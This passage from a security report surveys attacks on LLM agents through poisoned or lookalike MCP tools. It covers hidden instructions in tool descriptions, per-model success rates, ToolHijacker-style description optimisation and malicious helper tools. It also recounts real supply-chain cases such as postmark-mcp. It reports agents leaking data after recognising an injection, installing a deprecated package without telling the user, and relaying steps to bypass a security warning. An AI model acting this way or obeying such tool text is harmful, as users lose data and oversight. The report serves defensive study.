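A faulty definition of success can also count attacks that never happened. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) rechecked their own experiment with four small open models and found an error in their scoring program. When a model completed an authorised task with two tools, the program recorded a normal result if the description was clean and an attack if it was poisoned. Corrected scoring reclassified 58 attacks as ordinary completed tasks, leaving three verified transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding. The experiment's 10,200 runs also contained only 180 distinct requests, because the models gave the same answer every time they received the same input. A large number of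 test runs may therefore provide less evidence than it appears to.

### Are more capable models easier to fool?

Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both concluded that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable. A plausible reason is that, to carry out a hidden instruction, a model has to connect it to the user's request and then write a correct call to another tool, and a weak model may fail at either step.

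In MCPTox, turning on reasoning in Qwen3 models raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at each of four model sizes. This comparison is the paper's best evidence because everything else stays the same. In Zhang and colleagues' test, hidden instructions in tool descriptions worked on Claude 4 Sonnet in 66.9% of cases and on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 4.9%.

Model size predicts obedience less well, even in these studies. The largest Qwen3 model in MCPTox, with 235 billion parameters, had a lower rate (50.6%) than the 32-billion one (58.5%), and the 14-billion model did better than the 8-billion one. Llama 3.3 70B never obeyed a hidden instruction in a description in Zhang and colleagues' test, although other types of attack often worked on it.

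Shaikh and Montaruli's results contradict the claim at the top of the range, where Anthropic's newest models had the lowest rates. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 stayed below 2%, while the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 obeyed in 12.5% and 14.5% of cases. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor, Mistral Large 3. The researchers infer that a provider's work on safety training predicts resistance better than a model's size or age does. This is a reasonable guess from the pattern, but they didn't measure that work.

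Results are just as mixed when the hostile text is in the data an agent reads, the fifth leak case. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models, with a language model as judge. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 26.3% of the time, against the newer GPT-5.4 12.6%, and against the small GPT-5-Nano 8.4%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness across 13 leading models.

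The claim described many 2025 models fairly well, but it does not always hold. A model's capability determines whether it can carry out a hidden instruction, and its training strongly affects whether it will. A model may therefore obey poisoned descriptions very rarely because it is too weak to be useful to an attacker or because it recognises the attack, and only recognising the attack is a useful defence.

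### Model resistance as a defence

The best models now often recognise attacks. In MCPTox almost no model refused, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, and obeyed in only 8 of 530 cases. Choosing such a model reduces the risk from known attacks more than any framework Shaikh and Montaruli tested, and requires no other change to the system. They advise organisations to treat the choice of model as a security decision.

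An explicit refusal also tells the user that something is wrong with a tool, but models usually resist without explaining why. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted in 453 cases and gave a reason in only 17, so in the other 436 the hostile server could have stayed connected without the user knowing there was a problem.

In 4 of the 10 cases where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the instruction as a prompt injection but still made the tool call that leaked data. The paper does not establish why. A host therefore cannot assume that a model has stopped because it gave a warning, and if calls run automatically, the warning may reach the user after the data has leaked.

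Every model in the study failed at least twice. A low average failure rate can be falsely reassuring, because attackers don't pick scenarios at random. Since 93.5% of cases had the same verdict in both runs, a description that has worked on a given model has a good chance of working on it again, and an attacker who finds one can publish it to everybody.

Shaikh and Montaruli also tested every model on the same scenarios, built from published attack techniques, and they acknowledge that some models may have been trained on similar attacks. Li and colleagues found that attacks can succeed more often when the attacker adapts the text, with gains of more than 10 points in most settings. They did not test the 2026 models that resist best, so their paper does not show how much adapting the text would raise a rate of 0.4%.

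In a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate AI agents through instructions planted in emails, files and web pages. In nearly all scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent performed a harmful action, and in most, the agent's final answer also had to conceal this from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and beat every model, with success rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, one attempt in 200 succeeds, and each attempt costs very little. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks. However, participants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually can't, and they planted instructions in outside data instead of tool descriptions.

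Better models also fail to stop attacks that don't depend on persuasion. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older and newer models on WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to agents. When the attack relied on the wording of a description, average call rates for the malicious tool were 13 to 18 percentage points lower in newer models in three conditions and the same in two. When the attack exploited how WebMCP registers tools, newer models still called the malicious tool 94% to 100% of the time.

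Users have no guarantee that a model's behaviour will stay the same. Eight of the 18 models in Shaikh and Montaruli's study ran under names that the provider can reassign to an updated version, and the researchers say that no provider contractually commits to resistance to injection.

### Five reports to vendors, all rejected

Because frameworks passed every description straight to the model, Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations that maintain the frameworks. The organisations rejected all five.

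The maintainers of the MCP software kit rejected a report about rug pulls. They said the host should protect against these by reviewing tool calls, and that a change notification would not help because the attacker controls it. LangChain responded to a report about unchecked descriptions by saying its library should pass on exactly what the server supplies and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". It said the software was working as intended when another report described calls that skipped the check against a tool's input format.

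Microsoft replied that an attacker targeting its AutoGen framework would already have to control the server, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. (The AG2 framework in the experiment is a separate, community-run offshoot of AutoGen.) Haystack's maker, deepset, likewise called the behaviour a matter of trusted configuration and expected users to vet outside servers as they would any other external service, but agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

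Shaikh and Montaruli call the result an "accountability vacuum", in which those responsible for each layer expect someone else to deal with the problem. That description is fair overall, though the vendors' individual answers are defensible. A library that silently rewrote descriptions would break legitimate tools, and Microsoft and deepset are restating the supply-chain view from April 2025, that whoever connects a server is responsible for deciding whether to trust it. But neither framework checks whether anyone has made that decision. If the vendors' position stands, the host or the organisation that deploys the agent has to do the vetting, and Shaikh and Montaruli's own advice to deployers includes an allowlist based on server identity.

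## How a lookalike tool wins the agent's choice

A hidden instruction works only if the model obeys it, and the newest models often don't. With a lookalike tool, the attacker only needs the model to call the wrong tool while doing what the user asked. That tool's code then copies whatever it receives.

In April 2025, Narajala, Huang and Habler named the problem "tool squatting" in *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting*. They define it as deceptively registering or describing a tool or other resource to mislead agents or exploit the way they discover tools. The term comes from domain squatting, in which somebody registers a web address that resembles a well-known one.

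The definition covers more than imitation. In one of the paper's two worked examples, an employee edits the description of the company's own data tool so that agents also send sales figures to an outside service. The tool and its server are genuine, so this is closer to tool poisoning. In the other, a rogue administrator registers a fake code analyser, which has no genuine rival, gives it access to every code repository and uses it to plant back doors. The paper calls the case where a fake tool sits beside the real one "MCP server spoofing", and the main remedy it proposes is a registry that only administrators can add to.

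Later researchers measured how often the agent picks the fake when the user has connected both it and the real tool. Attackers can influence that choice through the fake's name or description, or by presenting it as a companion to a trusted tool.

### A copied or nearly identical name

If a real mail server and a fake one both offer `send_email`, and both entries reach the model under that name, the model's call does not show which server it is for. A host that neither adds server identifiers nor rejects duplicate names would have to drop one tool or send the call to whichever one its code found first. The attacker's tool could then run because of the order in which the servers loaded, without the model choosing between the two.

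Identifiers ensure that each call goes to the server the model picked, but the model can still pick the wrong server. If the host builds the identifier from the name a server reports for itself, an attacker can choose a name that looks official.

An attacker can also avoid the collision by using a slightly different name. In MCP Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues copied real tools, added a version suffix to each copy's name, and placed the copy beside the original with the same description. They combined this with another attack, in which the copy returned a false error message containing an instruction, and counted a success only if the instructed harm showed up in the workspace. The combined attack succeeded in 14.62% of cases on average across ten models, ranging from 0% for GPT-5 to 35% for Qwen3 8B. They didn't report how often models chose the copy.

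The models must have chosen the copy more often than that, because some of them called it and then ignored the error message. The false error worked on DeepSeek-V3.1 85.25% of the time when the malicious tool was the only one available, and 13.75% of the time when the real tool was there too. Dividing the second rate by the first suggests that the model chose the copy about one time in six, if it was equally likely to act on the error in both tests. This is only a rough estimate, because the same division gives an impossible result for Llama 3.1 70B (over 100%). Still, a suffix alone seems to have had little effect on which tool the stronger models chose. The order of the tools may have reduced that effect, because the real tool comes first in the paper's example and some models tend to choose the first entry.

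### Why one tool's wording can shift the choice

According to *ToolTweak* (2025), models most commonly choose a tool by its name, description and input format, all written in ordinary language. The model can't inspect the tool's code, and it has no information about its publisher unless the host adds it. When two tools offer the same function, the user's request gives no reason to prefer either, so a small difference in wording may decide nearly every case. The same difference would hardly matter between a mail tool and a weather tool.

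In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave an agent running Qwen2.5 a standard Google search tool and a malicious search tool whose description advertised quick responses. The agent called the malicious tool for all 30 test questions. The tools' actual speed played no part, because the model had only the publisher's claim about it.

Llama 3.1 responded least to improved descriptions and often chose a tool because it was listed first. Two genuine search tools, You Search and Jina Search, also held up fairly well against the improved fakes. The researchers attribute this to features of the genuine tools' descriptions that already made models more likely to choose them. An honest publisher can therefore protect a tool to some extent by advertising it well, but if many publishers do so, the model will be choosing based on competing advertisements.

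### A description that promotes the tool

The crudest way to use this effect is to boast about the tool, which Zhang and colleagues call preference manipulation. They put one sentence in front of a copied description, saying roughly that the tool was the best in the world, and again combined the lure with a second attack to measure harm. The table compares the results with those for the name suffix. Each model's figure appears to come from about 80 cases, so small differences mean little.

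| Lure | Second attack | Average success, ten models | Lowest and highest model | Second attack alone, with no real tool to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix on the name | False error message with an instruction | 14.62% | 0% to 35% | 39.21% |
| Boast in the description | False error message with an instruction | 30.38% | 1.25% to 62.5% | 39.21% |
| Boast in the description | Reply that poses as a new request from the user | 32.44% | 0% to 65% | 45.69% |
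| Boast in the description | Unneeded input field that asks for the model's name | 42.50% | 5% to 86.25% | 76.50% |

With the same second attack, the boast worked about twice as often as the suffix. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate rose from 13.75% with the suffix to 55% with the boast, so by the earlier rough division the model chose the fake about two times in three.

These figures can understate how often a model selects the fake tool, as GPT-5's results show. With the unneeded input field, the success rate was 86.25%. That attack succeeds only if the model calls the fake tool and fills in the field, so GPT-5 must have called the boastful tool in at least 86.25% of those cases. The success rates were only 1.25% with the false error and 0% with the false user request, but these low rates don't show that GPT-5 avoided the boastful tool. Those two attacks almost never worked on it even when it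 had no other tool to call. Its resistance to instructions in a tool's reply didn't help it choose between tools.

GPT-5 also completed the user's task in 96.25% of the same cases, so the user would have had little sign of the leak, although the stolen information was only the model's name.

GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern. The boast succeeded in half or slightly more of its cases with the two deceptive replies but in only 5% with the extra field, even though the model had filled in that field 95% of the time when it had no alternative. The model can see the field in the tool's input format before choosing, which may have made it less likely to pick the tool, but the paper does not establish this.

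### The attacker's aim as a formula

An attacker who wants to do better than a boast has to define "better". The user might write "email the invoice to the client", "send Ana the report" or "let my landlord know about the leak", and the fake tool should win every time. Two research teams state this aim in nearly the same form:

S(d) = (1/m) × Σᵢ [ M(qᵢ, T ∪ {d}) = d ], summed over i = 1, …, m

Here d is the fake tool's description, T is the set of descriptions of all the other tools, and q₁ to qₘ are m different wordings of the same task. M(qᵢ, T ∪ {d}) is the tool the model picks when given the wording qᵢ and all the descriptions. The square bracket equals 1 if that tool is the fake and 0 if it isn't. S(d) is therefore the share of wordings for which the model picks the fake. If the model picks it for three of four wordings, S(d) is 0.75. The attacker looks for the d that makes S(d) as large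 as possible.

The attacker controls only the tool's description, d. The user words the requests, the set T depends on what the user has installed, and the host's developer or the user selects the model M. The attacker substitutes invented requests, publicly available tools and a stand-in model for these, then uses software to revise the description based on which tools the stand-in picks. The attack depends on the real model making similar choices.

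If an allowlist stops the host from adding d to the set, the model cannot pick d, and S(d) is zero however good the wording is.

### ToolHijacker

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built an attack of this kind, ToolHijacker, in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*. They assumed that the attacker could not see the user's tools or requests and could not query the target model.

They also accounted for a step that the formula above leaves out. An agent with thousands of tools can't show them all to the model, so search software first makes a shortlist of tools whose descriptions resemble the request. Wording that gets a fake tool onto the shortlist may not help it win the model's final choice, and vice versa. In one test with GPT-4o, a description that only matched the task made the shortlist every time, but the model picked it in 5% of cases. A description written only to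 win the final choice succeeded in 63% of cases, and combining the two succeeded in 99%.

The main experiments used two collections of tools, MetaTool with 199 and ToolBench with 9,650. For each collection, the team chose seven tasks and wrote 100 wordings of each. The model chose from a shortlist of five tools, and an attack succeeded if it picked the fake one. Success rates across eight models ranged from 70% to 100%, though no model reached 100% in every test. Claude 3 Haiku was the hardest to fool. GPT-4o picked the fake tool 96.43% of the time on MetaTool and 85.14% on ToolBench, even though those attacks used another company's model, Llama 3.3 70B, as a stand-in for it.

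The size of the ToolBench collection gave little protection against a fake tool. One fake added to its 9,650 genuine tools still reached the shortlist at least 95% of the time. Large company catalogues and public registries may therefore be vulnerable to a single bad entry too.

Simple hand-written commands did much worse than ToolHijacker. On MetaTool, they succeeded against GPT-4o between 0.43% and 32.14% of the time, partly because a tool description made up of orders doesn't resemble a user's request, so the tool seldom makes the shortlist. Two methods of training models to resist injected text, StruQ and SecAlign, did not solve the problem. ToolHijacker still succeeded 99.71% of the time against a model trained with StruQ.

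ToolHijacker's descriptions still contain plain commands to choose the tool. A user who reads a description, or a scanner that uses a language model, may well notice them.

### Refined descriptions without commands

*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) presents a method for writing fake tool descriptions that are meant to be hard to detect. The method requires each fake description to stay close in meaning to the genuine one, and it favours text that reads naturally. The resulting descriptions look like ordinary product copy, with a mild claim to be reliable or precise. Scanners flagged very few of them, and participants in a small study found them no more suspicious than the originals.

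The team collected tools from the official MCP list of reference servers and wrote ten requests for each tool. They used seven to refine the description and kept three for the test. They removed any request that named a tool, since the name would have determined the model's choice. In the main test, the agent saw ten tools: the genuine one, the fake and eight others. An attack counted as a success if the model picked the fake instead of the genuine tool.

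Llama 3.3 70B picked the fake in 88.65% of cases with 10 tools and in 80.14% with 20. This was also the stand-in model, so the attacker had effectively rehearsed against the target. The fairer test is on models that played no part in the refinement:

- GPT-5 picked the fake in 92.13% of cases.
- Qwen-Coder2.5-32B, a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen team, picked it in 90.78%.
- Qwen3-32B picked it in 79.43%.
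- Qwen3.8-27B picked it in 75.18%.

On requests from the MetaTool collection, the rates for these four models ranged from 74.46% to 90.07%. The percentages are consistent with about 141 test requests per model. With that many requests, a single one changes a model's rate by about 0.7 points, so a gap of three or four points is weak evidence of a real difference between models.

With no attack, Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct tool 81.70% of the time. It chose the fake more often, 88.65% of the time, although the two figures come from different sets of requests. The fake's refined description probably explained the task to the model more clearly than the genuine publisher's did. A model with only descriptions to judge by could reasonably pick the fake as the tool best suited to the request.

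Dai and colleagues also repeated older attacks under the same conditions. One copied the genuine description and put it inside tags that marked it as important. Llama 3.3 70B picked this copy 48.22% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a random choice between two identical tools. A method that rewrites descriptions in the style of advertisements reached 43.26%. ToolHijacker reached 75.17% on Llama 3.3 70B and 80.85% on GPT-5 but only 42.55% on Qwen-Coder2.5-32B, so success against a stand-in model does not always carry over to another model.

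Having more genuine tools to choose from lowered the fake's success rate only moderately. The fake won 79.14% of the time against two genuine tools that suited the request, and 75.88% against three. An attacker can also add more fakes, because a server may offer several tools and the host loads them together. With three fakes against one genuine tool, a fake won 95.03% of the time. In tasks that required several tools in sequence, the fakes' success rates were 82.5% and 80.1% on two collections, similar to those for single requests.

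### What the rates mean for 1,000 email requests

Suppose a company's employees send their agents 1,000 email requests in a month, and both a genuine mail tool and a fake one are connected. If the two tools had identical descriptions and the model picked between them at random, the fake would receive 500 requests. The table shows how many it would receive at the measured rates. The last column shows the number expected if the model picked at random among all the tools that suited the request.

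| Test | Rate at which the model picked the fake | Requests sent to the fake | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, 10 tools | 88.65% | 887 | 500 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 20 tools | 80.14% | 801 | 500 |
| GPT-5, 10 tools | 92.13% | 921 | 500 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, three genuine tools suit the request | 75.88% | 759 | 250 |

Installing three genuine mail tools would reduce the number of requests the fake receives from 887 to 759. That is a small gain for the trouble, and the fake would still receive about three times as many requests as it would if the agent chose at random.

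These are averages over many tasks, and a particular fake mail tool could do better or worse. They count selections rather than thefts, but for a lookalike the two are nearly the same because its code can copy everything in the call. Unless somebody stops the call or blocks the tool's connection to the attacker, each of the 887 selections results in a copied email.

An attacker can do damage even with a low success rate. At the 14.62% that MCP Security Bench reports for the name suffix, the attacker would get at least 146 of the 1,000 emails, and one of them might contain a contract or a password.

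### A tool that attaches itself to a trusted one

A fake can also collect data without replacing the real tool. Li, Cui and colleagues studied tools that present themselves as a useful step just before or just after a trusted tool. The agent still calls the trusted tool, and the user gets the expected result. The log contains the call a reviewer would look for, along with a call to the fake.

Malicious helper tools can exploit small difficulties in using real tools. For example, a Yahoo Finance news tool requires a company's stock ticker, the short code used on exchanges, so a malicious helper offers to convert company names into tickers. GPT-4o already knew the tickers and didn't need the helper, but called it anyway. A YouTube search tool requires its input in an unusual format, so another helper offers to prepare it. Other helpers offer to explain error messages, check database commands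 before they run, or inspect the user's request for prompt injection. An agent tends to call the prompt injection checker at the start of a task, which gives the helper the user's whole request under the pretext of security.

Once the agent calls the helper, the attacker can request more data through an input field. In one demonstration, a tool presented as an address validator also had a field for the user's current location, supposedly to check that the two matched. If the location had come up earlier in the conversation, the agent supplied it. A helper can also alter data. In another test, when the agent was looking for Netflix's share price, the helper replaced Netflix's ticker with Nike's.

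To find out how many real tools were vulnerable, the researchers wrote software that generated a malicious helper for each one and tried it on an agent running GPT-4o. They tested 37 tools from the LangChain framework's collection and 29 from LlamaIndex's. For 50 of the 66 (75%), the agent called the helper before or after the real tool in at least one of five rounds. The helpers obtained data from the context of 48 tools in a harvesting test and tampered with the data of 45 in a separate test.

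The 75% counts every tool on which the attack succeeded at least once in five rounds, which is a lenient standard. It is not the share of requests that the attack captured. Among the affected tools, the median success rate was still 100% in both collections when the helper came before the real tool, and 60% for LangChain tools and 80% for LlamaIndex tools when it came after. Placing the helper first also worked on more tools, 47 against 35, perhaps because an agent that needs to prepare an input has more reason to look for help than one that already has its answer. The sample excludes tools that needed a paid account or a complicated set-up, including many that handle a company's most valuable data.

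Some helper tools come close to tool poisoning because their descriptions give the model commands. The researchers found that a modest description was not enough to get one address helper called before a tool for searching Yelp, the business directory. It succeeded after its server supplied a new description telling the model to always use the helper first. A rule against such commands would be hard to enforce because some honest tools include them too. For example, LangChain's collection has a database query checker whose description tells the agent to always use it before running a query.

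Defences against prompt injection made little difference in a smaller test with ten of the vulnerable tools. Without a defence, the agent called the helper in 77.78% of attempts when the helper came before the real tool. A detector that looked for instructions in tool results only lowered the rate to 76.92%, because the helpers returned ordinary data without instructions. Filtering out tools that the task did not need lowered it to 67.44%, but the filter sometimes removed the real tool too.

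### Newer models

The models in these experiments are mostly old. Li, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4o in their main study, and Shi and colleagues tested no newer generation. The newest models Zhang and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Dai and colleagues included Qwen3.8-27B, from a family announced in August 2026. None of the four teams tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5, which all did comparatively well against hidden instructions in Shaikh and Montaruli's study.

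That resistance may not carry over to lookalike tools. A model trained to recognise an attack looks for text that tries to make it do something the user didn't ask for. A refined lookalike description contains no such text, and calling the tool is what the user asked for. GPT-5's results in MCP Security Bench are consistent with this, since it ignored nearly all the false errors and false user requests but still called the boastful tool. Qwen3.8-27B did better than the older Qwen3-32B by about three or four points on each collection, but with this number of requests the difference could be chance.

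A future model could learn to ask the user which tool to use when two offer the same function. But to identify the genuine tool, it would still need information beyond the descriptions, such as a publisher's identity that the host had checked.

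## How fake servers reach users, and the recorded cases

The researchers who measured how agents choose between tools connected the fake tools themselves. A real attacker has to get a user to install one, usually by publishing a server under a trusted name where people look for tools. Installing a local server may be enough for the attack to work, because the publisher's code runs on the user's machine as soon as the host starts the server.

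### From publication to installation

Many servers are ordinary software packages distributed through npm, PyPI and similar sites. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) notes that these servers inherit the sites' problems, such as stolen maintainer accounts and malicious uploads. Publishing on npm takes only an account and one command, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025).

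npm has tightened its rules over the years. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* lists compulsory two-factor login for the top packages in 2022 and signed records of where a package was built in 2023. These measures make it harder to steal an account or forge a package's origin. They don't stop someone from opening an account and publishing under a company's name that the company has not yet used there.

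Dedicated MCP server catalogues vary widely in what they check. UpGuard (2026), a security company that sells monitoring for brand impersonation, compared four of them in April 2026. The table gives its figures and the official registry's ownership check.

| Registry | Servers | What it checks about a publisher |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP Registry | 57 | Lists only official servers from established service providers |
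| Official MCP Registry | About 1,000 | Publisher controls the GitHub account or domain in the server's name; no "verified" label |
| Smithery | Over 3,500 | Accepts community servers; an "official" badge marks verified vendors, and 8% of 847 sampled servers had it |
| MCP.so | Over 17,000 | Unmoderated; some servers have "featured" or "official" labels, with vague criteria |

GitHub's registry offers the best protection against impostors, but it is too small for many users. Developers tend to search Smithery or MCP.so because those catalogues list the tools they need, according to a second UpGuard article (2026).

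OX Security, another security company, submitted a proof-of-concept malicious server to 11 marketplaces to test whether they would notice it, and 9 accepted it, according to getcommit.dev's *MCP's Security Crisis Is Architectural, Not Accidental*. The test had no victims. It shows that an attacker could have listed a malicious server in most of those marketplaces, but not how many people would have installed it.

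Users can also reach a fake server by mistyping a name. UpGuard collected 18,000 settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from public GitHub repositories. Many server names in the files were nearly identical. Most differed only in capital letters, but some had the kind of altered characters that typosquatters exploit by registering slight misspellings of well-known names. UpGuard's second article concluded that developers were "already installing" mistyped servers. The files are weak evidence for that, because the name in a settings file can be a label that the user typed for a correctly installed server.

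Configuration files can also spread one person's mistake. If a developer copies a colleague's file with the wrong package name or web address, the developer's host will connect to the wrong server too, even if the developer never looked at a registry.

Sometimes the agent picks the server. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs on coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. Because the research covered only such sessions, the 98% doesn't show how often agents choose abandoned servers. The packages were genuine, but some had serious flaws that nobody will fix. In one session, the agent looked up the package, learned that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway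 without telling the user. Models also sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register one and wait for an agent to install it.

After installation, an update can replace a local server's code without any action by the user. If the command that starts the server in the host's configuration names the package but no version, the host may run the newest version. Specifying a version does not always prevent this, because the other packages the server depends on can change too. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reported that servers with fixed versions still silently downloaded new dependencies in tests by the security company Corelight.

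### postmark-mcp

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, an npm package named postmark-mcp, sent a copy of every email to an outsider.

Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as password resets and receipts. A Postmark employee, Jabal Torres, had created a genuine MCP server of the same name, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. Its code was on GitHub, and its four tools sent emails with or without a template, listed the templates and reported delivery statistics. Postmark explained in its *Security Alert* that it had not published this server on npm before the incident, so the name was still available there.

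The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025), from a security news site, identifies the package's publisher as an npm user called "phanpak". This user copied Postmark's code from GitHub and released it under the same name, and the copy worked as described. The publisher's linked GitHub profile looked trustworthy because it showed regular contributions to various projects, and Semgrep thought it belonged to a genuine developer.

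Koi and Postmark both count 15 clean versions before the attack. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied each email to an outside address, which the other recipients couldn't see. Koi found no other change.

The model wrote an ordinary call to a mail tool, and the server's code then added the outside address where the model could not see it. The publisher did not have to deceive the model, so even one that ignored every hidden instruction would have leaked the email.

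The extra recipient appeared only in the records of sent emails, so Postmark told users to check their email logs. A confirmation window would not have helped, because the user would have approved the call as the model wrote it, without the extra recipient.

The attack combined two of the five leak cases. Users installed a lookalike, and the publisher later made it harmful. A reviewer who read the code of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong except that Postmark had not published it.

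#### How many people used it

Koi reported about 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that a fifth of these were in active use, or about 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. On those assumptions, the attacker would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), from Thailand's computer emergency response team, gives 1,643 total downloads before the package was removed. The two download figures are compatible, since ThaiCERT dates the first upload to 15 September and the package was online for only about ten days. Neither figure counts victims, because some downloads were of clean versions, automated systems also download packages, and one organisation may download a package several times. Koi's figure of 300 organisations is therefore a rough guess, and Koi named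 no victims.

ThaiCERT's dates also conflict with Koi's description of the tool as legitimate "for months". If the package appeared on 15 September, its publisher released all the clean versions in two days. Users would have had little time to trust the package from experience, so they must have trusted it mostly because of its borrowed name, working code and apparently genuine developer.

#### Discovery and removal

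Koi's automated scanner flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed, and its researchers then found the added line. Koi published its findings on 25 September, eight days after the release. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, recorded the package as malicious the next day.

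Deleting the package prevented new installations, but copies already on users' machines could keep sending emails to the attacker. Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and that its own services were secure. It told users to remove the package and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

Semgrep correctly concluded that users could have avoided the attack by using the genuine server from GitHub, but they would have needed to know that the npm package came from someone else. The package had the same name as the GitHub server, and Postmark had no npm package of its own to compare it with.

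### The Oura copy and the OECD's entry

Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (February 2026) described a more elaborate imitation. An OpenAI engineer had published a server that let agents read sleep and health data from the Oura smart ring. Attackers copied the project on GitHub and spent months making the copy look popular.

According to Straiker, a security company, the attackers first published a clean copy of an Oura MCP server, which four more accounts copied. Straiker judged these accounts to be fake because they were new and had similar activity patterns. About a month later, another account published a harmful version that listed the earlier accounts as contributors but left out the original author. The attackers then submitted this version to registries including MCP Market, where it appeared next to legitimate projects. It was still listed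 there when The Hacker News' *SmartLoader Attack Uses Trojanized Oura MCP Server to Deploy StealC Infostealer* (2026) reported the case.

The visible source code matched the genuine server's. The harmful part was an extra file in the downloadable archive, which installed a program called SmartLoader and then StealC, a program that steals browser passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys. Unlike the postmark-mcp attack, this one did not depend on what passed through the tools, so a user could lose every saved password without ever asking the agent about sleep data.

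Straiker wrote that the campaign exposed "thousands of developers" but gave no count of infected machines. Its most useful evidence shows how easily an attacker can create the copies, contributors and activity on GitHub that developers rely on as signals. Anyone who compared the two projects could have spotted the fake because the original author was missing from it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents. In April 2026 it added *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes*, an AI-generated summary of a four-month attack that used lookalike servers and malicious copies of projects to steal credentials. The entry doesn't name the campaign, but it was probably the Oura attack, because UpGuard's article from the same month also describes that attack as lasting four months.

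The OECD's entry is poor evidence of a separate campaign or of the damage such a campaign caused. Its summary describes attackers stealing credentials, but the monitor classified the matter as a hazard (a plausible future harm), not an incident. The explanation, also AI-generated, states that no incident had yet occurred and discusses the threat quantum computers pose to encryption. The monitor seems to have classified a general security article that mentioned the attack in passing. Straiker's report is the better source for what happened.

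### More than 800 fake skills and servers

The same malware appeared in a much larger operation in 2026. *AgentBaiting* (2026), by Island, a company that makes a secure web browser for businesses, identified about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 posed as MCP servers or as skills, which are packages of instructions that teach an agent to do a task. They imitated connectors to Gmail, WhatsApp, Databricks and other products. The number of new AI-related repositories peaked at nearly 300 in April.

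Many of these fakes contained no working server. One supposedly offered 263 tools for Databricks, a data analysis platform, but its download contained only a launcher, a script interpreter, and a disguised script. A user who tried to install it would have infected their machine before an agent could call any tools.

Island found more than 600 listings for the fake skills and servers in public registries, including Glama, LobeHub, MCP.so and MCP Market. Island couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted each one or the registries had collected them automatically. Some registries reproduced the attackers' installation instructions along with the download link, so users could also reach the malware through a more reputable site.

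The operation's files had more than 14 million downloads by July 2026, but this is a poor measure of how many people installed fake servers. The figure covers about 200 repositories from the whole operation, and the three most prominent examples in Island's report posed as a web-page parser, a CV reader and an image generator. People may also have downloaded files without running them.

Island's researchers then tested whether agents would recommend the fakes, a technique they call AgentBaiting. They asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free Walmart MCP server, and both recommended the same malicious repository as their top choice. Claude Code, asked for a skill for writing cinematic prompts, recommended a legitimate one but also passed on the malicious one's installation steps, including how to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs, it noticed the suspicious contents and refused.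 The tests show that an agent can lead users to a fake server, but they don't establish that this has happened to a real victim.

Attackers have also targeted collections of skills. In February 2026, the OECD's monitor recorded hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent platform (*Malicious AI Agent Skills Turn OpenClaw Into Malware Delivery Platform*, 2026).

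### Fake servers for cryptocurrency traders

The best evidence of money reaching attackers comes from an operation that the security company Apiiro calls MIOU. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reported Apiiro's findings on 3 December. Two fake servers posed as tools for Lighter and Aster, cryptocurrency exchanges that award traders points, and offered to check a user's trading volume and points. They could affect only users who copied one of them from GitHub and configured an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline to start it.

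In a test on an isolated Windows machine, the server downloaded an encrypted program about 18 seconds after starting. One part of the malware stole data, while another waited for the user to copy a cryptocurrency address and replaced it with an attacker's. The attack didn't need to mislead the model, and it began before the agent's first tool call, so asking the user to approve each call would have been too late.

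The attackers' 23 replacement addresses received about $49,900 at November 2026 prices, not counting transfers between the attackers' own wallets. Victims may have lost a different amount, and Apiiro published no count of victims. The total may also include payments from people who used neither fake server.

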